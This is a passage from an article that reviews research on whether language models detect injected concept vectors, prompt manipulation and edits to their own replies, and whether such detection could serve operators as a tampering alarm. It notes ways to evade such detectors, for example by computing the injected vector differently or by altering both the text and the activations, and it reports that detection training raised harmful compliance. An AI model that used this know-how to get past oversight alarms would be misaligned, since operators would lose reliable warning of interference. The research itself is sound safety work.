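Here α is the injection strength, s is how far the vector points along the carriers' direction, g₀ is the gate's activity without an injection, and w is how strongly the carriers suppress the gate. The gate's activity now falls whichever way the activations move. The real circuit has many carriers covering many directions, so it can respond to such different concepts.

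The shape matters because the reports might have a simpler explanation, which is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model say "yes" and others don't. To test this, the researchers computed the average difference between the vectors for concepts that Gemma often detected and those for concepts it often missed. They then split each vector into its component along that direction and the remainder, and swapped each part separately between the two groups. Swapping the component along the direction reduced detection of the often-detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping the remainder reduced it nearly as much, to 44.4%. The direction therefore doesn't explain everything, since the first swap would then have reversed the results.

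They also took pairs of easily detected concepts, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected the difference and its negative separately. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger a report. Both triggered a report for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of rarely detected concepts.

A concept's position along the single direction still accounts for 31% of the variation in detection rates, compared with 62% for a model that uses thousands of transcoder features. The direction runs from words like "confused" and "ambiguous" to words like "facts" and "knowledge", and steering along it makes Gemma's ordinary replies more assertive. Some concepts may therefore be easier to detect partly because their vectors make the model more willing to assert things.

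### What changes the default answer

The circuit works by weakening a default "No", so it depends on that default being stable. Macar and colleagues tried seven prompts on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B. Neither model gave false alarms with the original prompt, a version that let the model talk about any concept, or a version with a claim that injections were rare and a request for caution. Both made fewer correct reports and more false ones when the prompt didn't mention injections or when it described an injected thought as "on the tip of your tongue". A rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma but not in the larger Qwen.

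The role the model plays also matters. Gemma still detected some injections, without false alarms, when the researchers swapped or removed the user and assistant roles. But it reported injections that hadn't happened when they rewrote the conversation as an exchange between Alice and Bob, or as a story about an AI.

The researchers measured the zero false-alarm rate using prompts that gave each trial a number from 1 to 10. Some numbers outside this range caused false alarms, and "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect apples.

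### Where in training it appears

Gemma before post-training can't tell injected trials from undisturbed ones, but comparing the two versions doesn't show which stage of post-training makes the difference. Macar and colleagues therefore turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published copies from successive stages. After pretraining comes supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies. The next stage is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces

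loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

where y₊ is the preferred reply and y₋ the rejected one, π is the probability the model gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one more than the copy did. This makes DPO a contrastive method, while supervised finetuning only ever raises the probability of the sample replies.

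After supervised finetuning, OLMo had a high false-alarm rate and reported injections less often when there was one than when there was none. After DPO, its false-alarm rate was near zero and it detected some injections. Macar and colleagues then ran their own versions of the training on 5,000 pairs, starting from the supervised model except where the table lists a different starting point.

| Training | Hits minus false alarms (percentage points) |
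|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 |
| Another contrastive method | +14.3 |
| Supervised finetuning on the preferred replies | −13.5 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected swapped | −21.8 |
| DPO on the pretrained model, with no supervised stage | +8.4 |

The benefit comes from the contrast between good and bad replies, because training the model only to imitate the same preferred replies had no benefit. The subject of the replies mattered much less. Pairs about code, mathematics or science each gave the model some ability to detect injections, and pairs in various languages worked as well as the full mixture. Safety examples alone gave the smallest gain, 3.8 points with an uncertainty of 2.7.

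Macar and colleagues didn't find out why contrastive training has this effect. Post-training removed Gemma's false alarms and barely changed its hit rate, so a plausible explanation is that the training mostly taught the model to answer "No" reliably, and an injection can then disturb that answer. The top gate's upside-down V is also much weaker in the pretrained model, which fits this explanation. The transcoders used for that comparison were trained on the finished model and may describe the pretrained one badly, but replacing whole MLP outputs, which doesn't involve transcoders, also failed to find any important layer in the pretrained model.

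DPO alone doesn't reproduce the full effect. The researchers' best run on the pretrained Gemma reached only +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for Google's finished model, and raising β to 0.1 made the result negative.

### Separate parts for "whether" and "where"

A transcoder only approximates the model, but Zou and colleagues found a similar division of labour without using one. In their ten-position test, three smaller models had to answer with the label of the disturbed token or with "none". The researchers scored each answer from the probabilities for its first token, so the model couldn't draw on its earlier output and no second model had to grade the reply. They used six kinds of label, including digits and letters in normal and shuffled order. The table gives the average over all six, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

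| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% (44.5–65.3) | 89.4% (73.3–96.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% (27.2–71.6) | 62.8% (13.3–96.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% (39.0–84.2) | 87.8% (50.0–100) |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models can locate injections. But they also falsely report injections on undisturbed prompts, about 11% of the time for Qwen, 12% for Gemma and 37% for Llama. With shuffled digits as labels, Llama named a position on 26 of 30 undisturbed prompts. Each of these rates comes from only 30 prompts, but they are all well above the zero that Macar and colleagues found with open-ended questions.

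The scores for locating injections are also close to a best case. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that worked best for each model, and the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to. They then searched each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located most accurately.

Attention heads, units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, carry out the computation that the researchers studied. The researchers found 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers of each model, 3–4% of its total, that affect whether it reports a disturbance. Copying the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injected disturbance into an undisturbed run produced false reports, and copying them the other way suppressed true ones. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position the model names. When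 the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model named the router heads' position on 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3–5%. Supplying the router heads with the right position didn't fully restore the report when the gate heads were in their undisturbed state.

These gate heads differ from the gates in the larger Gemma, which are MLP features that support "No". Attention probably matters much more here because the tasks differ. Macar and colleagues keep injecting until the model answers, so the disturbance is already present at the answer. Zou and colleagues disturb one earlier token, and only attention can carry information from that token to the answer.

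### The failure with random directions

Zou and colleagues also replaced the concept vectors with random directions of the same length. When the labels were digits in normal order, the models located 0.8%, 6.7% and 0.0% of the random directions, compared with 48.3%, 71.6% and 84.2% of the concepts. They also didn't report disturbances more often than on undisturbed trials. Llama, for example, named a position on 24.9% of trials with a random direction and 30.0% of undisturbed trials.

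The researchers conclude that the mechanism responds to what someone injected and isn't a general detector of large changes. Their comparison between concepts and random directions exaggerates the difference, because the concepts were the best of thousands while the random directions weren't selected. Still, 600 random directions per model produced no sign of detection, so a large change alone isn't enough to trigger it. Concepts that the models located well caused changes in the gate heads only 4–22% larger than concepts they located badly. The bigger difference was in how well the changes lined up with what the heads were reading.

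An alarm signal can therefore carry little information about its cause and still respond to only some causes. What it misses may also depend on the kind of disturbance, since the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could locate noise and dropout.

### Removing the habit of denial

If post-training supplies a default "No", it may also make that default too strong. Macar and colleagues suspected that models learn to deny inner states as part of learning to refuse requests, and tested whether this habit hides correct reports by removing the refusal direction from Gemma. They computed it at each layer by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones, then took it out of the residual stream:

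h′ = h − w · (h·r / ‖r‖²) · r

Here r is the refusal direction, and w sets how much of it to remove. The researchers tuned w separately for 14 groups of layers so that the model would stop refusing but stay coherent.

At an injection strength of 2, the hit rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. The rate at which the model both detected and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. Both detection rates started low because strength 2 is half the usual setting, which the researchers chose because stronger injections made the altered model incoherent.

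Some or all of the nearly sixfold increase in detection could come from a lower response threshold. The altered model's d′ is about 1.8. The original's d′ depends on its true false-alarm rate, which is uncertain even though the measured rate was zero. If the true rate was 1%, d′ was about 1.1 and the model became more sensitive. If it was 0.1%, d′ was already about 1.85, and removing the refusal direction only made the model more likely to say "yes". In both cases, a signal the model already computed now reaches the reply more often.

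The effect also appears in other models. In a simpler version of the test on five models, the best-case gain in hits minus false alarms from removing the refusal direction ranged from 14.6 points for OLMo to 58.2 for Gemma, while removing a random direction mostly didn't help. The refusal direction is also separate from the gates, since the top gate kept its upside-down V after the researchers removed that direction.

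Further DPO training had a similar effect. The researchers used about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred reply affirmed that the model has something like inner states and the rejected reply denied it. In most of the five models, the training increased hits and kept false alarms near zero. Pairs that favoured an emotional style caused many false alarms, and pairs that favoured tentative wording had no effect, so a change of tone doesn't explain the gain.

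### A single trained vector

Macar and colleagues also tried to strengthen detection by training a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the output of one MLP on every trial, with or without an injection. The rest of the model stayed the same. The training used 400 concepts and two target replies, one that reported an injected thought and named the word, and one that denied any injection.

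A bias vector at layer 29 raised detection by 74.7 percentage points on 100 concepts that weren't in the training, and raised the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 54.7 points, with no false alarms. Detection must have started below about 25% in this test, lower than in the main experiment. The vector has few numbers compared with the model's 27 billion weights, so it probably can't build a new detector. It also helped with injections at layers after its own, and the layers where injections worked best stayed much the same. The researchers conclude that the vector mainly amplifies what the model already does.

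However, in the middle layers, the vector contains a general push towards "yes". It also suppresses the top gate and makes features in the last few layers contribute more to the report, so the signal seems to take a partly different route. But a simple push towards "yes" would cause false alarms, and there were none.

The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge, and some got worse. Macar and colleagues gave Gemma exam questions with hints and measured how often its written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. The vector lowered that rate from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on a harder set. It also made Gemma worse at recognising prefills. With the vector, Gemma's replies in both tests were about half their usual length or shorter, perhaps because the target replies in training were short and assertive.

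### Training a dedicated detector

Rivera and Africa went further by fine-tuning seven models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others, some in languages such as Hindi and Swahili. Qwen 2.5 32B went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5% and named 71.2% of the concepts. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%. None of the models gave a false alarm in the main test, though Gemma 2 9B did so on 4–6% of trials in a separate test of where in the prompt to inject.

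Part of their case that models could learn this comes from statistics. If activations vary around an expected value μ with covariance Σ, the best test for a known vector v computes

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ)

and reports an injection when s is large. The strength of the signal relative to ordinary variation is α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), where α is again the injection strength. An injection is therefore easiest to detect in directions in which activations rarely vary. Detection should also rise steeply once α passes a certain point, and it did. Gemma 2 9B detected nothing at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

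A test of this kind works like a template and misses vectors that don't match it. Rivera and Africa computed concept vectors in ten other ways and scaled them all to the same length. The trained model detected 89–96% of those that closely resembled the training vectors. It detected 1% of the vectors from principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most. Those vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.29 with the training vectors (1 would be the same direction). An attacker could avoid this detector by computing the vector differently.

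Rivera and Africa also trained the model to ignore random noise. In one-eighth of the detection examples, they injected noise and trained the model to report no injection. The model later ignored 94% of noise injections, which they count as correct because the noise had no meaning. An operator who wanted to know about any interference would count these as misses.

Detection training had serious side effects. Gemma 2 9B's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the effect of the new weights by 30% recovered most of these losses but cut the detection rate from 95% to 77%. The Qwen models' scores fell less, but Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering after the training, up from 1%. When Rivera and Africa steered it towards compliance at the highest strength, it complied with 55%,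 compared with 19% for the original model.

The same training makes models easier to steer into wrong answers to factual questions, partly because the trained models stay fluent under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen's answers were incoherent and so couldn't be the wrong answer that the steering aimed for. Rivera and Africa also suggest that the computation that produces the report doesn't feed back into the computation that produces the answer, so the model can report the steering without correcting for it.

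### An existing ability or a new detector?

Removing the refusal direction provides the best evidence that models already have the ability, because it requires no examples of injections. The bias vector also supports this conclusion, but less strongly, because it was trained on such examples.

Training created more of Rivera and Africa's detector, but it also built on something already in the model. In the trained Gemma 2 9B, injected vectors for different concepts turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the layers. Their average cosine similarity with it rises from about 0.2 at the injection layer to 0.75 at the last. Multiplying the injected vector by a matrix and adding a constant predicts the result well, and injecting this prediction straight into the last layer triggers detection as effectively as the full process. The untrained model transforms injected vectors just as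 regularly, but towards a direction that doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing process towards the report. This is compatible with a narrow detector, since training added the link between certain directions and the words "I detect".

Supervised finetuning works here because the examples are about injections, whereas the finetuning that failed to produce the ability in OLMo used general conversation. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, similarly trained small models to identify which sentence someone had disturbed, and the models' scores on two standard ability tests barely dropped. Such training therefore doesn't have to cause the damage seen in Gemma 2 9B.

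A model can also score well after training without reading the internal state it reports. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained the small model Llama 3.2 1B to report how active one of its own neurons was. Its reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for neurons in late layers. The model had learned to estimate the value from other information that usually accompanies it. The researchers call this causal bypass. Training on overwritten values as well as natural ones fixed most of the problem. The improved models could report on tokens at new positions in the text, but not on neurons or layers that weren't in the training.

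Detectors trained on injections largely avoid causal bypass, because a model can't tell from the prompt alone whether there was an injection. They risk the opposite problem, which is tracking artificial changes but not natural values. Tang and colleagues consider this anomaly detection rather than a model reading its own state. Anomaly detection would be good enough for an alarm if the training covered the anomalies that matter. Rivera and Africa's results show how narrow the coverage can be, but not that it has to be, because they trained their models to ignore random noise and didn't test whether a model could learn to report it.

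## Does the model detect tampering, or anything unusual?

Rivera and Africa trained their models to report one family of injected vectors. Models without such training also answer "yes" after some injections, but the answer alone doesn't show why. The injection may push the model towards "yes" whatever the question, which would make the answer useless as an alarm. Or the model may detect a real irregularity but respond the same way to a strange request. The answer could then serve as an alarm, but it wouldn't distinguish tampering from other unusual events.

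### Questions whose answer is plainly "no"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and injected a concept only at that sentence's tokens. They then asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there, and told it to answer YES or NO. As a control, they made the same injections but asked factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. For each question they computed

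L = logit(YES) − logit(NO)

shift = L with the injection − L without it

net signal = shift on the detection question − shift on the control question

L is positive when the model favours YES. Subtracting the value of L without an injection removes the model's ordinary preference, and subtracting the shift on the control question removes any push unrelated to the question the researchers asked. A model that detects injections should have a clearly positive net signal.

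Llama's net signal averaged −0.01 logits over 40 combinations of layer and strength. The strongest injection at the first layer raised L by 3.19 on the detection question and by 3.22 on the control. Across the 40 combinations, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost equal. Their near-equality matters because two shifts can be highly correlated even when one is always larger than the other.

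Before the comparison with the control, that injection seemed to give a detection accuracy of 97.3%. This figure corrects for the model's strong preference for NO (L was −3.96 without an injection). The injection raised L by 3.19, to −0.77, so the model still favoured NO on average. Only injections in early layers pushed it towards YES. From layer 8 onwards, injections lowered L slightly on average on both questions.

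*Introspection Fine-Tuning*, in which Hahami and colleagues trained small models to locate injections, reports the same correlation for the same model, layers and strengths, so it isn't independent confirmation. An appendix gives the same figures for different layers and strengths and concludes that the "yes" answers are genuine. That doesn't follow, because if a model shifts just as far towards "yes" when asked whether 1+1=3, its shift on the detection question isn't evidence of detection.

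### Why the choice of control matters

Lindsey ran a similar control on Claude Opus 4.1, using unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and found no rise in "yes" answers. Very strong injections made the replies incoherent, but the strength used in the main experiment did not. One explanation is that large models don't have the problem. Another is that Lindsey counted answers, which can hide a shift in the scores behind them. If only two answers are possible,

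P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

and the same shift can have very different effects. In this invented example, an injection raises L by 6 on both questions.

| Question | L before | P(yes) before | L after | P(yes) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | −3 | 4.7% | +3 | 95.3% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −12 | 0.0006% | −6 | 0.25% |

Someone who counted answers would conclude that the injection affects only the detection question. A good control question therefore needs a similar starting L. Lederman and Mahowald's stranger questions, such as whether the model could feel its hands, probably come closer to this than general-knowledge questions do.

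Lindsey also considered a different bias, in which the injection makes the model less confident in whatever answer it would have given. In the simplest version, the injection multiplies L by a number k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, an L of −4 becomes −2, which looks like a push towards "yes", while an L of +4 becomes +2, a push towards "no". Researchers can separate the two biases by also asking questions whose answer is "yes", such as whether the Earth is round.

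On such questions, 14 open-weight models from five families give mixed results individually, but the overall pattern fits a loss of confidence. Confident "yes" and "no" answers both tend to move towards zero, and a question's starting L largely predicts how far it moves. The net signal averages about zero across the 14 models, but it ranges from −2.83 logits in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to +4.14 in a 1.7-billion-parameter one, so size alone doesn't determine which models pass. None of the models shifts significantly further towards "yes" when the question names the injected concept than when it names an unrelated one, which fits a signal that carries no information about what was injected.

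Pearson-Vogel and colleagues ended the injection before asking about it, and used control questions to rule out a general bias. For Gemma 3 27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that a general push towards "yes" explains the findings poorly. A loss of confidence is harder to rule out from the circuit alone, because injections in that model work by weakening "No".

The objection therefore defeats the yes-or-no result for Llama 3.1 8B. It's much weaker for Opus 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B, and it explains part of the hit rate for the two large models Lederman and Mahowald tested.

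### Asking where the injection was, or how strong

Hahami and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B again with a task in which a push towards "yes" couldn't help. They listed ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked the model which it was. They repeated each trial with the injection in every position, so a preference for a particular number couldn't raise the score. When the injection was at layer 2, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, against 10% by chance. When it was at about layer 11 or later, the model did no better than chance.

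In a second task, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. For injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time with strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% with strengths of 2 and 6. For injections at layers 15 to 30, its accuracy averaged 47%, where guessing would give 50%.

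So the model that failed the yes-or-no test still had information about where the injection was and how large it was. This is good evidence that the disturbance leaves a usable trace, but these tasks don't test whether that trace can serve as an alarm. In the location task, the researchers started the model's answer with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so the model only had to supply a number and had no option to report that nothing had happened. When Zou and colleagues offered "none" as an answer in their similar task, models also named positions on undisturbed prompts.

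Hahami and colleagues traced how the model finds the injected sentence, using a version of the task with five sentences and an injection at layer 2. In the next layer, all 32 attention heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The answer formed more slowly, with accuracy through the logit lens rising from 28% at layer 4 to 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Later layers gradually reduced the disturbance. An injection at a late layer leaves too little computation to turn the disturbance into an answer. Hahami and colleagues attribute the ability to the general-purpose mechanisms that process ordinary text, not to a specialised circuit for introspection. On this account, the injected sentence may simply stand out, as an odd sentence would.

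In *Introspection Fine-Tuning*, Hahami and colleagues extended both tasks to three Llama and three Gemma 4 models. At the best layer and strength, Llama 8B picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time and Llama 3B about 65%, while Llama 1B stayed at or below the 20% expected by chance. The Gemma models, with 2, 4 and 26 billion parameters, reached about 85%, 90% and 95% accuracy when comparing the strengths of abstract concepts.

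These results are best cases. Averaged over layers and strengths, Llama 8B identified which of ten sentences contained the injection only 16.8% of the time, and it compared injection strengths correctly 44.1% of the time, which is below chance. An attacker chooses the layer and strength, so the averages are closer to what an operator could count on.

The model was trained on sets of ten sentences, one of which had an injection, to make the correct sentence number more probable. This raised Llama 1B's average from 9.6% to 60.6%. The average reached only 28.2% when every training injection was at layer 3, and 14.9% when the training vectors were random noise, so both the variety of injections and the kind of vector mattered. The larger models gained less, with Llama 8B rising from 16.8% to 28.3%.

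Hahami and colleagues also argue that the skill transferred to strength comparison, which the training didn't include. Llama 1B's average on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2% after a version of the training that also taught it to name the concept, but guessing would give 50%. Every training example was disturbed, so the models didn't learn when not to report a disturbance.

### The same report after a strange prompt

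Success on these tasks doesn't show that a model can distinguish a change to its activations from a change to its text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which they leave the activations alone and fill the prompt with statements such as "You can't stop thinking about [concept]" and "All that matters is [concept]." They used 32 concepts, from apples and sushi to malice and patience.

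A model that detects interference with its activations should report ordinary injections but not gaslighting, whereas a model that reacts to anything odd should report both. Singh and colleagues tested this with two designs. In the two-way design, the prompt says that the researcher injects a thought on half of the trials and does nothing on the rest, and the model must choose between these options. The gaslight trials use the same two options, although neither describes them accurately. In the three-way design, the prompt says that a third of the trials involve an injection, a third a manipulated prompt and a third nothing, and the model must identify which kind it faces.

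| Model | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reports injections, with few false alarms on undisturbed trials, but also reports an injection after gaslighting | Near chance, with a strong preference for "injection" |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reports some injections, with few false alarms on undisturbed trials | Guesses at random on both kinds of interference |
| Gemma 3 27B | Reports some injections, with few false alarms on undisturbed trials | Mostly answers that nothing happened |
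| Qwen2.5-72B | Almost never reports an injection, with or without one | Chooses either kind of interference at most 7.7% of the time |

In the two-way test, a model might reasonably choose "injection" for a manipulated prompt, such as one saying that the model can't stop thinking about sushi, because that is the nearest description available. The three-way test adds an option for prompt manipulation, and no model passed it. With a second version of the three-way prompt, Llama 3.1 70B answered differently but still failed, attributing injections to injection and to prompt manipulation about equally often.

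The four failures aren't equally informative, though. Qwen hardly detected injections, so it had almost nothing to confuse with gaslighting. Gemma mostly stopped reporting any interference once there were three options, which shows that its reports are fragile but not that it mistakes one kind of interference for the other. Most of the evidence that models confuse the two comes from the two Llama models. The larger one readily reported injections but couldn't distinguish them from a manipulated prompt.

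The injection's location may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues searched for the layer and strength at which each model detected injections best, and the best layer for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early passes through almost all the layers that process ordinary text, so its effects may resemble those of different words in the prompt. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two-thirds of the way through the model. No one has tested whether models confuse those later injections with odd prompts.

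Singh and colleagues also concede that training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two. Their result shows that these models don't acquire the ability on their own.

### Two conditions for introspection

Behind the experiment lies a stricter idea of introspection than "the model says yes at the right time". Singh and colleagues set two conditions. The first is privileged access: the correct answer must depend on something in the model's activations that nobody could recover from the text. In terms of mutual information,

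I(t; y) is low, and I(h; y) is high

where t is the text, h the activations and y the correct answer.

In some apparent demonstrations of introspection, the model could answer from the text alone. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, models saw sentences with labels derived from their own activations and had to predict the label for a new sentence. The labels were based on a direction from a classifier trained to separate moral violations from harmless acts, so a model could do well by judging the sentences. When Singh and colleagues trained the classifier on shuffled labels, which broke the link with morality, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label. Concept injection avoids this problem by design, because the text is the same with and without the injection.

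The second condition is second-order computation, which takes as its input a representation of another of the model's computations. Using activations can't be enough to meet this condition, because everything a language model does uses them. For example, a model uses its activations when it labels a film review as positive, but nobody calls this introspection on its representation of the review.

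A simple rule illustrates the gap:

report an injection if ‖h‖ > τ

Here ‖h‖ is the norm, or length, of the activations and τ is a fixed threshold. The rule uses information that a reader of the text doesn't have, so it has privileged access. But it only tests a number and doesn't represent the computation that produced it. Models don't follow exactly this rule, since they mostly fail to report random vectors of the same length as concept vectors. A more selective test on the activations would face the same objection.

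Singh and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle the question, even if a model passed the three-way test. They look for separate circuits for doing a task and monitoring it, or for failures that affect only one of the two. For instance, a person can answer a question correctly but be wrongly unsure of the answer, which suggests that confidence has a separate source. They consider the circuit in Gemma a first step towards such evidence, but just as compatible with ordinary anomaly detection.

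One reply is that this definition of introspection is too demanding. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay that shares many of the doubts, sets out several less demanding ones. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan require an accurate report with a causal link to the internal state it describes. Lindsey requires accuracy, grounding (the report depends on the state), internality (the link runs inside the model, not through the words it has written) and some internal representation of the state as the model's own. An early, correct "yes" after an injection can meet the first three. If so, the model has access to a change in its activations, even if an odd prompt can trigger the same mechanism. Dizziness similarly gives people information about their bodies, whether it comes from a fairground ride or an ear infection.

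This reply works for access, but it does not settle whether Lindsey's fourth requirement is met, because a report with no content is little evidence of what the model represents. Another objection in the essay is that an anomaly signal may not concern the model itself. Training consists largely of predicting text written by others, so the signal might equally mark something odd about the supposed author. Lindsey also suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism, so the two sides disagree less about what the model computes than about whether to call it introspection.

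### What an alarm gains and loses

An operator doesn't need to settle the definition, but does need to know what sets the alarm off. A signal that responds to odd text as well as altered activations covers more of the problems an operator cares about. For example, the gaslight prompts are attempts to manipulate the model, and an operator would want a warning about them. Such a signal would also be useful for processing ordinary text, which is a plausible reason for it to exist. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests that noticing odd combinations of concepts could help a model direct its later processing.

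According to the same essay, a mechanism that detects injected concepts and gaslighting may miss other irregularities, because each attention head extracts particular information.

The cost appears when the operator has to interpret an alarm. Suppose that the only possible causes are tampering and a strange but harmless request. Then

P(tampering | alarm) / P(strange request | alarm) = [P(alarm | tampering) / P(alarm | strange request)] × [P(tampering) / P(strange request)]

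The first factor on the right measures how well the alarm separates the two causes. If both are equally likely to set it off, the factor is 1, and the alarm doesn't change their relative odds. If there were one tampered conversation for every 1,000 strange requests, the ratio would be the same among the conversations that set off the alarm. The alarm would still be useful for filtering out ordinary conversations.

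Undisturbed trials use a standard prompt with nothing odd in it beyond the talk of injected thoughts, so false alarms on them don't measure this problem. Llama 3.1 70B looks reliable at telling tampering from these trials, but poor at telling it from gaslighting. The odd prompt may be acting as a cue, much as a familiar-sounding question can give people a false feeling of knowing the answer.

### Can a prompt reproduce an injected state?

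A detector could distinguish tampering from unusual text only if altered activations differ from those that text can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that they do, in the sense that the two will not match exactly. A model has a finite vocabulary and a limit on input length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one set of activations, so the activations that text can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a vector moves the activations off one of these points, and the chance that they land exactly on another is zero.

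For the proof, they take any two prompts, s and s′, and define

g(Θ) = ‖r′ − (r + v)‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights, r and r′ are activations that the model computes, and v is the steering vector. The activations r come from s while the vector is in use, and r′ come from s′ without it. A match would make g equal to zero. The function is smooth in a strong sense (real-analytic), and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g isn't zero, which excludes the first case. Someone could choose a vector specifically to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely diverge again at the next.

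The main theorem for practical steering covers vectors that are the difference between two averages, each over at least two prompts. Lindsey's method uses a single prompt for the concept, so the theorem as stated doesn't quite cover it, although a companion result for random vectors suggests the same conclusion.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three models with roughly half a billion to a billion parameters. Their algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at each position until one reproduces the given activations. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but failed at the first token for every steered prompt. When they forced it to choose the nearest token each time, it mostly returned the original prompt, and the model then replied in its usual way. In another test, they tried to make a model answer harmful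 requests by showing it up to 64 examples of such answers. With more examples, the model complied more often but its activations moved further from the steered ones, so similar behaviour can come from quite different internal states.

This doesn't overturn the result from gaslighting, because the theorem concerns only exact matches. Injecting a vector a billionth as long would also put the model in a state that no prompt produces, but no useful detector would respond to it. An alarm depends on whether any prompt produces a state close to the injected one, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Singh and colleagues suspect that some prompts do, which is consistent with the theorem. Even a large difference between injected and prompted states helps only if it appears in the features that the model uses for its report.

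An operator can use the difference more directly by recomputing the activations from the full text of a conversation and a trusted copy of the weights, then comparing them with a record of the original run. A mismatch beyond rounding error means that something other than the text changed the activations. Checking every conversation this way would take a lot of compute, so an alarm that goes off in the same way for tampering and strange requests could still help the operator choose which conversations to check.

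## Does a model notice when its own words have been edited?

Recomputing a conversation's activations can expose an added vector but not a change to the text. If someone rewrites a model's earlier reply, the model processes the new version in the ordinary way, and its activations match the edited words. An operator who keeps a trusted copy of every reply can check the conversation against it. Without such a copy, the model's own reaction may be the only clue. To react correctly, the model has to compare the words attributed to it with what it would have written, or with what it was about to write.

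### Comparing a word with an earlier plan

Lindsey tested this with a one-word answer. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks for the word that comes to mind, but prefills the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or if it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replies that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer in two ways. It could reread the sentence and work out what it would have said, which any capable reader could do. Or it could draw on the activations it computed before the prefilled answer, which already contained a prediction of the next word. To test whether those earlier activations matter, Lindsey added the vector for "bread" to them while the model read the sentence, without changing the text. Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept the word as its own, and it made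 up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one reply, it then called its own reason bizarre and withdrew the claim.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. The matching vector reduced disowning more than a vector for an unrelated word did, so general interference doesn't explain the effect. Injecting the matching vector after the prefill, while the model read the question about the prefilled word, had no similar effect. The model therefore seems to check the word against something it computed before the word appeared.

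It is less certain that that something is an intention. The vector might make the sentence seem to be about bread, which would make "bread" a reasonable answer even if the model never planned to say it. Lindsey also asked the model to copy the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten it, but a model could copy a sentence correctly and still associate it with bread.

The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. Two-thirds of the way through, at the layer where Opus 4.1 best detected injected thoughts, it had no effect on whether the model disowned the edited words. Detecting injected thoughts and noticing edited words probably depend on different mechanisms, so a model good at one may be poor at the other. The experiment also shows that someone who can change both the text and the activations can defeat the check by making the model accept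 the edit.

### Replacing every "the"

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, altered longer answers while the models were still writing them. Each model answered a simple factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is, without being asked whether anything was wrong. Whenever it wrote "the", a program replaced that word with an unrelated one, such as "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 100 questions with each of 101 replacements, which were 100 everyday words and the phrase "Mandela effect". This gave 10,100 trials for each of 19 open-weight models.

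One measure of their reaction is surprisal, which is high when a model gives a token a low probability:

s = −ln p(token | all the text before it)

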